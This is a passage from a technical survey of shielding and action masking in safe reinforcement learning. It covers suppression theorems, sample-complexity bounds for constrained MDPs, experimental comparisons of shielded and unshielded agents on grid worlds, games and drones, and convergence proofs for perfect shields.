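Their theorem is about policies that give each action a score and turn the scores into probabilities, so that $\pi(a\mid s)$ is proportional to $e^{z_a(s)}$. The score is $z_a(s) = \phi(s)^\top w_a$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of numbers describing the state and $w_a$ is a list of weights for the action. In a neural network, $\phi(s)$ corresponds to the output of the layer before the scores. Let $a$ be an action that is invalid in every state the agent has visited so far, and let $s^*$ be an unvisited state where it is valid. The theorem has two conditions:

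- In every visited state, the invalid action is worse than the best valid one by some margin.
- The features of $s^*$ overlap with those of the visited states, in the sense that $\phi(s^*)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[c(s)\,\phi(s)\big] > 0$. The weight $c(s) = \pi(a\mid s)\,|A(s,a)|$ is large in states where the agent often takes the action and where the action is much worse than the policy's average. The difference from that average is the advantage, $A(s,a)$.

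Under these conditions, each training step $\tau$ lowers the action's score in $s^*$ by

$$\kappa_\tau = \eta\, \phi(s^*)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[c_\tau(s)\,\phi(s)\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If all $n$ actions start out equally probable, then after $T$ steps

$$\pi_T(a\mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}, \qquad K_T = \sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} \kappa_\tau$$

The proof uses the fact that the changes to all the action scores add up to zero. When the score of $a$ falls, the other scores rise on average, so they do not offset the drop in the probability of $a$. On the ledge, with three actions, a total drop of $K_T = 3$ would leave stepping off with a probability of at most 0.017 in cell 10, so the agent would try it on at most about one visit in 60.

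Even if the designer does not penalise invalid actions, an agent can become less likely to take an action where it is valid. In Craftax, a survival game that Zabounidis and colleagues used in their tests, an invalid action has no effect and earns no reward, but it wastes a step. The agent can descend to the next floor only from certain places. Without masking, the probability of descending from those places fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed under 0.01 for more than 100 million. It recovered only once the agent happened to visit those places often enough. In a set of connected rooms from the game MiniHack, the probability of opening a door when the agent was next to a closed one fell from 0.09 to below 0.001 without masking. With masking, the agent took both actions with a probability of about 0.5 or more where they were valid.

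Masking prevents the suppression because a masked action has a probability of 0 and contributes nothing to the gradient. The agent never takes the action where it is invalid, so it has no bad experience to carry over. (It also doesn't learn to recognise those states, which matters if someone later removes the mask.)

The suppression bound is exponential in $K_T$, which need not grow in proportion to the number of training steps. Each $\kappa_\tau$ includes the action's current probability in the visited states, so suppression slows as the action becomes rarer. If all states had the same features and the advantage stayed constant, the bound could shrink no faster than in proportion to $1/T$. Suppression at this rate is still enough to do harm when the agent needs the action at a particular moment that it seldom reaches.

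A common remedy for policies that settle too early is entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus, weighted by a coefficient $\beta$, for spreading probability over many actions. Zabounidis and colleagues derive a floor below which the suppressed probability cannot fall in the long run:

$$p_{\text{floor}} = e^{-r_{\max}/(\beta(1-\gamma))}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With $r_{\max} = 1$, $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the floor is $e^{-10{,}000}$, which is too small to offer any protection. A much larger $\beta$ would raise the floor, but the agent would also keep taking invalid actions everywhere else, which would slow training. The proof also has a weak point, because it applies the bonus in the unvisited state, while the training objective averages the bonus only over visited states.

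The theorem assumes that the features $\phi$ stay fixed, but a network changes them during training. To test whether the second condition is realistic, Zabounidis and colleagues compared the network's features between states where an action was valid and states where it was invalid. The correlation was at least 0.8 in masked training. In unmasked training it fell to about 0.3 for descending, so some overlap remained. The first condition is more likely to fail for unsafe actions. If an unsafe shortcut brings more reward than the safe route, training will make the shortcut more probable, and this may spread to unvisited states too.

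### Blocking useless actions as well

If having fewer actions to choose from speeds up learning, a designer could also remove safe actions that are never useful. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) propose this in *Safety through Permissibility*. They call an action non-permissible if it can never be part of an optimal solution, and their shield blocks such actions as well as unsafe ones. Despite the similar term, this is not a "permissive" shield, which would block as few actions as possible.

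On the ledge, staying is never optimal because it delays the reward. Blocking it leaves only the forward move, so the agent reaches the goal in 10 steps instead of 20, a much smaller saving than the 3,049 steps from the first block. The second block also leaves the agent with nothing to learn, because the designer has supplied the whole solution. In harder tasks, the designer has to know part of the solution to identify useless actions, and a wrong guess can block the best policy.

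Politowicz and colleagues treat unsafe actions as a special case of useless ones by assuming that every unsafe action earns the lowest possible reward and ends the episode. They argue that such an action can't be optimal, which is true in their test environments but not in general. Suppose an agent lost 1 point each time it moved forward or stayed on the ledge, lost 2 for stepping off, and gained nothing for reaching the goal. It would lose 10 points by walking to the goal, so it would maximise its return by stepping off immediately. The assumption also leaves out actions that cause a failure only later, such as accelerating when it is too late to brake. Politowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their shield checks a single step and cannot prevent failures that have become inevitable.

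The method of Politowicz and colleagues needs no model of the environment, only rules for when to reject an action. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the rules reject pushes that make a tilting pole tip further. The shielded agent converged after 200 episodes, while an unshielded one had not converged after 500. The difference was smaller in the video game FlappyBird, where the shielded agent took 1,550 episodes and the unshielded one took 1,750. Politowicz and colleagues regarded the blocked actions in these tests as both unsafe and useless, so the results do not show how much an agent gains when a shield blocks actions that are useless but safe. They also limited their analysis to deterministic environments.

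### When blocking saves little

The difference between 3,069 steps and 20 depends on how often the agent can fall and what happens when it does. If stepping off left the agent where it was, as staying does, the unshielded agent would need 30 steps to reach the goal. The shield would then save a third of the steps, as expected from the count of pairs. The saving is similarly limited for any unsafe action that doesn't affect the reward or end the episode early. For example, a robot that scratches the furniture but still finishes its task loses no training time.

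Rare dangers also make little difference unless they come late in the task. If only the first cell had an edge, the unshielded agent would need 21 steps on average to reach the goal. If only the tenth had one, it would need 39, because each fall would undo its progress through the first nine cells. A shield therefore speeds up training most when dangers are frequent or come late in a long task.

The benefit also shrinks as the agent improves. Once an epsilon-greedy agent with $\epsilon = 0.1$ has learned to prefer moving forward in every cell, it reaches the goal in 70 per cent of episodes without a shield. Blocking then raises its success rate by a factor of 1.4, compared with 1,024 at the start. A large jump-start is therefore weak evidence of how a shield will affect the agent late in training.

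Finally, the comparison assumes an agent that explores at random. *Directed Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tests several methods on a chain of 40 states, with the start in the middle and the goal at one end. Two of the four actions send the agent straight back to the start. A Q-learning agent that received a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions still took some steps at random, and it learned slowly because those steps kept sending it back. The directed agent chose a state to explore and took a random action only after reaching it, so it avoided most of these setbacks without a shield.

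The exponential saving from a shield is a saving over random exploration, though many practical algorithms explore more or less at random. Systematic exploration can also avoid exponential learning times. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) presents an algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimated reward of rarely tried actions. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return after a number of episodes proportional to $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. This matches the known lower limit for learning without constraints. The number of episodes grows with the cube of the episode length, whereas the random agent's time on the ledge doubles with every additional cell.

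### When the agent has to learn what is unsafe

So far we have assumed that someone knows in advance which actions to block. An agent that has to find this out for itself will have accidents and need more data.

In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) let the agent build its own shield. Whenever it takes a catastrophic action, the program adds that state-action pair to a table and blocks it from then on. Several agents can share one table, so that an action found to be catastrophic by one is blocked for all of them. On the ledge, a single agent using this method would fall at most ten times and reach the goal in fewer than 220 steps on average, which is most of the gain from a ready-made shield. A penalty for stepping off would have nearly the same effect on a Q-learning agent, since a single fall would give that action a negative value.

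The table works because the program can identify which action caused the failure. On the ledge that action is obvious, but a car's crash can become unavoidable well before it happens, and blocking the final action then doesn't prevent it. Shperberg and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent learns immediately whether an action was catastrophic. They suggest that in practice this information could come from running a simulator backwards or from an expert investigation like those that follow air accidents.

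An agent can instead learn to estimate the danger of each state, but the estimate depends on how the agent is expected to behave from then on. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) criticises an earlier method that estimates danger under the agent's current policy. An untrained agent that acts at random falls off the ledge in 1,023 out of 1,024 episodes, so by this measure even the first cell looks like a dead end. Under the safest possible behaviour, the first cell has a risk of 0. The paper's method estimates danger under the safest behaviour, so the agent can explore more.

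The cost in data is clearest for constrained Markov decision processes, in which the agent has to keep an expected total cost within a limit. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, consider a learner that has a simulator and knows the reward and cost of each step, but must estimate the transition probabilities. They compare a lenient requirement, under which the final policy may violate the limit by up to $\varepsilon$, with a strict one that allows no violation. In both cases the policy's return must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best that the limit allows. Liu and colleagues do the same for an agent that has no simulator and learns by acting. Apart from logarithmic factors, they need the following amounts of experience:

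| | Violations up to $\varepsilon$ allowed | No violation allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from a simulator (Vaswani and colleagues) | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$ |
| Episodes without a simulator (Liu and colleagues) | $\dfrac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$ | $\dfrac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$ |

Meeting the lenient requirement takes no more samples than learning without a constraint. The number of samples needed to meet the strict one depends on $\zeta$, the margin by which the safest policy stays within the limit. In the simulator case, $(1-\gamma)\zeta$ is this margin as a fraction of its largest possible value. If the fraction is one half, strict compliance takes 4 times as many samples as lenient compliance, and if it is one tenth, 100 times as many. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025)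 finds the same factor of $1/\zeta^2$ for tasks in which the agent maximises its average reward per step.

A small error in the estimated cost can make the best policy appear to break the limit. The learner must then use another policy, which may earn much less reward. Vaswani and colleagues show that to keep this loss below $\varepsilon$, the learner has to estimate the cost to within about $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid the additional samples in the worst case.

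These results concern limits on an expected total, while most shields evaluate single actions, but they suggest why a shield that tolerates no risk needs outside knowledge. If costs are never negative, $\zeta$ cannot exceed the limit, so the number of samples required grows without bound as the limit approaches zero. No finite amount of experience can show that an action with random outcomes has exactly zero probability of causing a crash. Someone has to specify which transitions are possible, but Carr and colleagues prove that the shield doesn't need their probabilities.

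## Measured effects on early performance and convergence

Researchers have compared shielded and unshielded agents in grid worlds, video games and simulated robots. Shields usually raised early performance and often sped up convergence. Their effect on final performance was less consistent. Some shielded agents ended with higher returns than unshielded ones, others matched them, and a few did worse. Most of these differences fit the ledge example, where blocking helped because an untrained agent kept falling before it reached the reward.

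### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues reported some of the first results in 2017. In their two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall. The smaller world also contained bombs, and the robot was not allowed to stay on them for more than two steps in a row. In the larger world, a second robot circled the centre. The first robot learned by tabular Q-learning, with a reward for each completed tour and a penalty for each safety violation.

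Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In the smaller world, the shield improved early performance and sped up convergence, but an unshielded robot eventually earned as much as the shielded one. In the larger world, only one version of the shielded robot found the best route.

That version also had the advantage of being able to propose three actions at each step, in order of preference, and the shield executed the first safe one. The program then updated the values of the rejected actions as well as the executed one, which gave the robot up to four updates per step. A shielded robot that proposed only one action settled on a worse route. Some of the apparent benefit of blocking in these grid worlds may therefore come from the additional updates.

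The next test used a simulated car that had to drive clockwise around a block. The car learned with a deep Q-network, which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network, and each crash brought a penalty and a restart. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed. The unshielded car improved throughout but was still crashing when the experiment ended, so its eventual performance is unknown.

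The water tank experiment gave a clearer result. Q-learning and SARSA, a similar algorithm, both found an optimal policy with or without the shield, but much sooner with it.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made no difference to performance. The player controls a submarine that has to pick up divers while avoiding or destroying other objects. The shield made the submarine surface before it ran out of oxygen and kept it from surfacing without divers while it still had enough oxygen. Alshiekh and colleagues do not explain the result. Perhaps most games ended in collisions, which the shield did not prevent.

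### Tasks with incomplete information

Carr and colleagues measured the jump-start directly by running random agents, with and without a shield, in six grid tasks where the agent cannot observe its full state. In Obstacle, the agent must find its way out of a maze with hidden traps, without knowing exactly where it starts or how far each move will take it. Without a shield, it hit a trap after about 12 steps on average. The shielded agent could not hit a trap, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps.

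The measured size of this jump-start depends on the penalty for hitting a trap. The agent earns 1,000 points for reaching the exit, loses 1,000 for hitting a trap and loses 1 for each step. About 95 per cent of the unshielded agent's episodes ended in a trap. If it reached the exit in all the others, its average return was about −910, compared with about 950 for the shielded agent. Without the trap penalty, the averages would be about 40 and 950, so the penalty accounts for roughly half of the jump-start.

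The jump-start was much smaller in Evade, where the agent has to reach a door before a faster robot catches it. The shield raised the random agent's success rate from about 1 per cent to 8 per cent. Reaching the door earns 10 points, so this increase adds only about 0.7 points to the average return.

Carr and colleagues trained agents on six tasks, using REINFORCE for 5,000 episodes and four other algorithms for 100,000 steps. The unshielded REINFORCE agents violated safety in an average of 3,153 of the 5,000 episodes, and the shielded ones never did. The shield greatly sped up convergence in Obstacle but barely helped in Evade, because it often blocked nothing there. When it did block a move, the agent could usually make another that was just as good or scan the grid to locate the robot. The blocked moves rarely led to a collision, so an unshielded agent seldom lost anything by taking them.

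Some unshielded agents settled on poor policies. In Avoid, an agent loses 1,000 points if a patrolling robot catches it and 1 point for every step. Without the shield or other help, the agent learned to avoid the larger penalty by staying in a corner the patrols could not reach, and the episode ended after 100 steps with its task undone. This earned it −100 points, while the best policy earns 991.

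Agents without a shield earned less because learning was difficult, not because an unshielded policy can't earn as much. When Carr and colleagues revealed the full state, REINFORCE quickly found the optimal policy in all six tasks, even without a shield. A shield also did not always lead to the best policy. In Intercept, where the agent has to catch a robot before it escapes, two versions of deep Q-learning struggled even with a shield.

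The shield lowered performance in one case, Refuel, where a rover with unpredictable movements has to cross a grid without running out of energy. The shield makes the rover turn back and recharge before it can stray too far from a charging station. When episodes lasted only about 13 steps, an unshielded rover that risked running out of energy often reached the goal in time, while the shielded rover never did. With longer episodes, the shielded rover could make several attempts, and its disadvantage faded.

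### Adversaries, slippery floors and wind

More recent experiments combined masking with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular policy gradient algorithm. In a test from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone has to deliver a package without hitting a building or a second drone. The shield assumes that the second drone is trying to cause a collision. Over five runs, the shielded agent quickly learned to make the delivery. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but it needed several times as much training. The shield in the water tank experiment also sped up learning and had little effect on the final return.

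Pranger and Könighofer obtained a different result in a similar task, also averaged over five runs. They used an extended version of MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds. The agent had to reach a goal while an adversary patrolled a fixed route. It gained 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 if the adversary caught it and lost 0.01 per step. The shielded agent learned the task quickly. The adversary kept catching the unshielded agent, whose reward stayed low throughout training. The unshielded agent could in principle have taken the same route as the shielded one, so the gap in reward at the end of training again reflects a failure to learn. The experiment doesn't show whether more training would have closed the gap.

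Pranger and Könighofer also compared shields with two risk thresholds, 0.01 and 0.001, in a world where the agent walks along a slippery cliff above lava. With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but kept falling into the lava. Its return only partly reflects these falls, because an agent that gets 1 point for reaching the goal and −1 for falling still averages 0.9 if it falls once in 20 episodes and reaches the goal in the rest.

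The choice of threshold mattered more in a second drone test from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, in which the wind blew the drone off course with a probability of 5 per cent per step. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and allowed a risk of 0, 0.03 or 0.05. The drones learned the following routes:

- Without a shield, the drone took the shortest and narrowest path, which had a relatively high risk of hitting a building.
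- With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them.
- With a threshold of 0, it flew all the way around a building.

The two shields that allowed some risk led to faster learning and a higher final reward than either no shield or the strictest one. The strictest shield lowered the final reward because it blocked a better route. The unshielded drone earned less because it settled on a suboptimal policy, although it was free to fly a little further from the buildings.

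### Two driving tasks with different results

Oh and colleagues found that the same kind of shield can speed up learning a lot in one task and very little in another. They trained a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of test tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Circle task, the car earns more reward the faster it drives along a circle, and it must not cross the square wall around the circle. In the Goal task, it must reach a fixed point without crossing a wall or hitting any of four pillars.

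The study compared two shields. The rollout-based shield simulates each action, followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and requires that the car can come to a safe stop. The value-based shield uses a learned safety value function. Both were paired with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. The baselines were SAC without a shield, which ended the episode after a violation, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to keep an expected cost within a limit.

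Over five runs per method, the rollout-based shield allowed no violations in either task. The value-based shield allowed some, but fewer than either baseline had. On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based shield converged much faster than all the others and reached a clearly higher return. On Goal, it converged only slightly faster, and both shielded agents ended with about the same return as unshielded SAC.

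Oh and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how often an exploring agent runs into danger. On Circle, the agent earns more reward by driving faster, but if it speeds up before learning to steer, it is likely to hit the wall. The shield prevents this, so the agent collects more useful experience. On Goal, the shortest route from a random starting point often avoids the obstacles, so the shield has less to prevent.

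The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly, which they could have done by, for example, adding pillars to the Goal task. It also doesn't explain why the value-based shield was less helpful on Circle, where unshielded SAC reached a similar return. The shield may have helped less there because it mistakenly let through some dangerous actions and blocked some harmless ones.

### Episodes, steps and hours

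Some reported gains depend on how the researchers counted experience. On the ledge, for example, the shielded agent finds the reward 1,024 times sooner if one counts episodes but only 153 times sooner if one counts steps, because shielded episodes last longer.

The same problem affects the REINFORCE results of Carr and colleagues, who measured training in episodes. In Obstacle, the shielded agent's episodes are initially longer and give it about four times as much experience as the unshielded agent's. Longer episodes don't account for the whole gain, however, because shields also sped up learning for algorithms whose training Carr and colleagues measured in steps.

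The most detailed figures on learning speed come from Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*. They trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight, using PPO with five runs per method. Their shield works by projection. They started every episode in a state from which the shield could keep the drone safe, and in some versions they penalised the agent in proportion to the size of each correction.

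Standard training took ten times as long as training with the shield and safe starts to reach 80 per cent of the agent's final return, but only 2.5 times as many steps to pass a return of 200, out of a maximum of 250. The choice of threshold therefore changes the measured speedup by a factor of four.

Standard training took less wall-clock time. The shield has to solve an optimisation problem before every action, so a training step with the full method took about five times as long. If the standard agent needs 2.5 times as many steps to pass a return of 200, but each step takes a fifth of the time, it gets there in half the time. The extra computation matters little on a real robot, where movements take time and a crash is expensive. Even in a more detailed simulation that included the drone's own software, the shield added only about 14 per cent to the duration of each step.

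Safe starts alone significantly improved convergence and the final return, so the shield was not responsible for the whole gain. An agent that starts in a random state may already be unable to avoid a violation, and it then spends the episode in a situation that a safe policy would never get into.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let episodes continue after a violation, because ending them early kept the unshielded agents from converging. Shielded agents therefore did not get longer episodes, unlike in the ledge example. The shield and safe starts still sped up learning, presumably because the agent spent its time in states that matter for the task. The shield would have looked even better if episodes had ended after each violation.

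### Weak baselines

Comparing a shielded agent with an unshielded one exaggerates the shield's benefit if the unshielded agent receives no penalty for violations, or a badly chosen one. In the smaller grid world of Alshiekh and colleagues, an unshielded robot with a large penalty did worse than one without it. If a shielded robot outperforms only the robot with the large penalty, its advantage may be due to that robot's badly chosen penalty.

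Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried several penalties and picked the best. They also trained agents in the more detailed simulation and then flew a real drone five times with each of them. The table compares the shielded agent that had the highest return with unshielded agents:

| | No penalty | Best penalty | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final return in simulation (maximum 250) | 200.2 | 210.3 | 214.1 |
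| Final return on the real drone (maximum 375) | 263.5 | 311.7 | 316.1 |
| Time per training step, first simulation | 2.3 ms | 2.8 ms | 11.6 ms |
| Time per training step, detailed simulation | 14.4 ms | 14.2 ms | 16.4 ms |

On the real drone, a well-chosen penalty closed more than 90 per cent of the gap in final return between the agent without a penalty and the shielded agent. In simulation, it closed almost 75 per cent, and the remaining 3.8 points are small compared with the standard deviation of about 14 points. Shielding's advantage in learning speed shrank less. The fastest agent with a penalty still took seven times as long as the fastest shielded agent to reach 80 per cent of its final return, and needed 1.8 times as many steps to pass a return of 200.

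Even with the best penalty, the agent violated the constraints in 67 per cent of its training steps in simulation, compared with 0.22 per cent for the shielded agent.

The final returns also depend on whether the shield was on during testing. All the returns in the table come from flights with the shield on, including those of agents trained without it. In simulation, the agent without a penalty scored 222.1 when it flew without the shield, more than the shielded agent's 214.1, but it broke the constraints to do so. The figure of eight extends slightly beyond the area in which the drone may fly, so the drone can't follow it exactly without leaving that area.

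Oh and colleagues tried several safety thresholds for the value-based shield and kept the one with the best combination of return and violations. Unshielded SAC's only penalty was the end of the episode, so a tuned penalty might have narrowed the gap on Circle. The other baseline, CPO, was also at a disadvantage because its networks had two layers of 64 units, while SAC's had two layers of 256, although Oh and colleagues describe the methods as having the same capacity. CPO learned slowly in both tasks, but on Goal it eventually reached the same return as the other methods.

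Some reward functions favour shielded agents. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. Its shields were effective even with small data sets, from which an agent can hardly tell good actions from bad ones. This resembles the jump-start in ordinary training. But in all four test environments, every unsafe state has a negative reward and every safe state has a reward of zero or more, so avoiding unsafe states automatically improves the score.

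### The cost of building the shield

Learning curves usually start when the agent begins to train, so they leave out the time spent building the shield. For small grid worlds, building one takes little time. Alshiekh and colleagues needed 2 seconds or less for each shield they timed. Carr and colleagues needed from 2 seconds for Obstacle, which has 37 states, to 167 seconds for Avoid, which has 5,976.

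These times exclude the work of writing the model. Pranger and Könighofer call this a major barrier to using shields, since it takes expertise that many reinforcement learning practitioners lack. Their software generates the model automatically, but only for its own grid worlds.

A learned shield can take more steps to train than the agent whose learning it speeds up. Oh and colleagues trained the safety policy behind their shields for 2 million steps, while the agents trained for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. With the shield's training included, the shielded agent used about 21 times as many steps as the unshielded one on Goal and 14 times as many on Circle. Training the safety policy presumably also caused violations, which the count of zero violations excludes. The rollout-based shield also runs additional simulated steps before each action, which the learning curve does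 not include.

The shield can be worth the extra training steps if many agents use it. Oh and colleagues point out that the same shield works for any number of tasks as long as the environment's dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same. Unshielded SAC converged on Circle within 150,000 steps, so the shield can save at most that many steps per task. If saving steps were its only purpose, the shield would have to be used on at least 14 such tasks to make up for the 2 million steps.

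Building a shield from recorded data requires enough samples. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the environment's transition probabilities from samples and computes shields that allow for errors in the estimates. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the researchers could not always evaluate these shields with few samples. A comparison that starts with a finished shield does not count the data collected to build it.

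### Knowledge the baseline lacks

A shield contains information about the environment, which should help an agent learn faster even if none of its actions are blocked. Carr and colleagues tested this in the Obstacle environment by giving an unshielded agent its observation, the set of states it might be in and a list of the actions a shield would permit at each step. This agent still did far worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation. It wasn't told what the list meant, so it still had to learn from accidents to stick to the permitted actions.

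Information about the current state helped shielded agents too. The shielded REINFORCE agent took about 2,000 episodes to learn the Obstacle environment from its observations alone, but learned much faster when it also received the set of states it might be in. If a study adds both a shield and this information, its results don't show that blocking alone caused the gain.

Brorholt and colleagues instead varied the information given to the shield. They compared a shield that had the true transition probabilities with one that had only the set of possible transitions and estimated their probabilities from the agent's experience. A third agent had no shield but received a penalty for violations. They repeated each run 100 times.

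In one of the five tasks, the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well and must not crash into it. When the shield used the true probabilities, the agent's final policy earned an average of 19.86, not counting penalties, and 4.5 per cent of its episodes were unsafe. With estimated probabilities, the average was 8.27, and about 4 per cent of episodes were unsafe. Both shields blocked actions, so the difference of more than 11 points comes from the probabilities they used. The unshielded agent earned 30.35, but 99.2 per cent of its episodes were unsafe.

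The estimated shield also changed the shape of the learning curves. At first it had no data, so it mostly permitted only the actions that looked close to the safest. After 1,000 episodes, the program computed a new shield from the data collected. Performance then dropped in three of the five tasks, because the agent had learned under the old restrictions and now faced what was effectively a different environment, but it recovered as training continued. A comparison made just after an update would therefore underestimate the shielded agent.

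## Whether a shielded learner still reaches the best safe policy

A learner behind a shield can still reach the best safe policy if the shield blocks every unsafe action, permits every safe one and stays the same throughout training. Few shields meet all three conditions, and a shield that improves with experience cannot meet the third. The consequences for the learner depend on which condition the shield fails to meet.

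### The shield as part of the environment

Alshiekh and colleagues treat the shield as part of the environment. With masking, the combined process is the original one with some actions removed. With replacement, every action stays available, but an unsafe action has the results of its substitute. In the corridor, a shield that turns "up" into "down" in cell 1 gives both actions the same result, a move to cell 2. Either way, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the chosen action, and the probabilities never change. The combined process is therefore another Markov decision process, so a proof that an algorithm converges on all such processes also applies to it.

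The proof holds even if the shield is wrong about which actions are unsafe, but the shield's rule for choosing substitutes must not change during training. The rule can be random, with probabilities that depend on the state and the proposed action, as long as those probabilities stay fixed. If a human operator chose the substitutes and grew more cautious every week, the same proposal in the same state would have different consequences early and late in training, and the proof would no longer apply.

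The learner may also need to observe the shield's state. In the grid world with bombs, for example, the shield has to count the robot's steps on a bomb to enforce the two-step limit. If the robot observes only its position, the process is no longer Markov from its point of view, because the shield sometimes lets it stay on the bomb and sometimes blocks it, depending on a count the robot can't see. How often the shield lets it stay depends on how long the robot has usually been there already, which depends on the robot's own policy.

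Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the learner observe the pair $(s,q)$, where $q$ is the state of the shield. This can make the learning problem larger, because each state of the environment may now occur with several states of the shield. The learner doesn't need to observe $q$ if its other observations already determine it. For example, the shield for the car near the edge depends only on the speed and the number of free cells, and the learner can observe both.

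### The theorem about perfect shields

The convergence argument doesn't establish that the best policy behind the shield is as good as the best safe policy without it. Oh and colleagues prove this for replacement shields. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action that the environment receives when the agent proposes $a$ in state $s$. They call a shield perfect if it meets two conditions in every state of the safe set $W$:

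- $\phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ for every proposal $a$, so the environment never receives an unsafe action.
- $\phi(s,a) = a$ whenever $a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$, so the shield leaves safe proposals alone.

The filtered process is the environment as the agent experiences it through the shield, with rewards $R(s,\phi(s,a))$ and transition probabilities $p(s'\mid s,\phi(s,a))$. The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that every episode starts in the safe set, and that neither the environment nor the shield changes. It has three parts:

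1. The agent stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever it proposes.
2. Any algorithm that converges on Markov decision processes with discounting and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered process, provided that its usual requirements, such as enough exploration, still hold there.
3. If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered process from every state, then running it through the same shield is safe and comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return of any safe policy.

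The first part follows from the definition of a perfect shield, and the second is the argument about the combined process. The proof of the third compares two Bellman equations, one for the filtered process and one for an agent that may only choose safe actions:

$$V_\phi(s) = \max_{a \in A}\Big\{R(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p(\cdot\mid s,\phi(s,a))}\big[V_\phi(s')\big]\Big\}$$

$$V_{\text{safe}}(s) = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V_{\text{safe}}(s')\big]\Big\}$$

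The first maximum is over all proposed actions $a$, but its value depends only on the executed action $\phi(s,a)$. The first condition ensures that every executed action is safe, and the second ensures that every safe action is executed for some proposal. Both maxima are therefore over the same safe actions, so the two equations are the same.

That equation has only one solution. Inserting two different value functions into its right-hand side gives results that differ by at most $\gamma$ times as much as the originals. Since inserting a solution returns the same solution, two different solutions would have to differ by at most $\gamma$ times their own difference, which is impossible when $\gamma < 1$. So $V_\phi = V_{\text{safe}}$, and the best return with the shield equals the best return of any safe policy.

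It remains to translate the learned policy $\pi$, which makes proposals, into the policy that the environment experiences. With finitely many actions, the latter takes action $b$ with probability

$$\pi_{\text{exec}}(b\mid s) = \sum_{a:\ \phi(s,a)=b} \pi(a\mid s)$$

If the agent's policy $\pi$ proposes "up" in cell 1 with probability 0.3 and "down" with probability 0.7, the executed policy $\pi_{\text{exec}}$ moves down every time. Proposing actions with $\pi$ behind the shield produces the same states and rewards as acting with $\pi_{\text{exec}}$ in the original environment, so the returns are equal. If $\pi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered process, $\pi_{\text{exec}}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe return.

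The result applies to the policy and the shield together. For example, with the shield in place, a policy that always proposes "up" in cell 1 of the corridor performs as well as one that always proposes "down" there.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem does not bound how long learning takes, and Oh and colleagues leave the convergence rate to future work. In the ledge example, the theorem would hold whether the algorithm needed ten episodes or ten million.

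The theorem's third part also starts from a policy that is already close to the best. Some algorithms converge to a policy that small changes can't improve, even though a very different policy would be better, and a shield does not prevent this. Deep Q-learning has no general convergence guarantee that could carry over to shielded learning, so the theorem is compatible with Carr and colleagues' finding that two versions of the algorithm performed poorly in one task even with a shield.

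The theorem compares the learned policy only with the best safe policy, so an unsafe policy could still earn more. "Safe" here means that the probability of failure is zero. At that threshold, a shield can be both safe and fully permissive, but Heck and colleagues proved that once the designer accepts some risk, no shield can be both in some environments.

Oh and colleagues' experiments do not test the theorem directly, because their shields were imperfect and relied on learned approximations of the safe set. The good returns suggest that an imperfect shield can be permissive enough for these tasks.

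### Shields that block too much or too little

If a fixed shield also blocks some safe actions, the learner still converges, but to the best of the policies that remain. The loss is zero if the best safe policy never uses a blocked action. Otherwise, suppose that in every state the shield leaves at least one action whose value is at most $\delta$ below that of the best safe action, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. An agent that always takes such an action loses at most

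$$\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the maximum loss is 10 points. The loss can be this large only if the agent has to take the second-best action at every step. A single detour per episode reduces the return by at most 0.1.

A shield can block safe actions even if its designer computed it exactly, because a coarse model includes dangers the real environment may not have. In that case the learner reaches the best policy that would be safe in every environment the model allows, which may be worse than the best safe policy in the real one.

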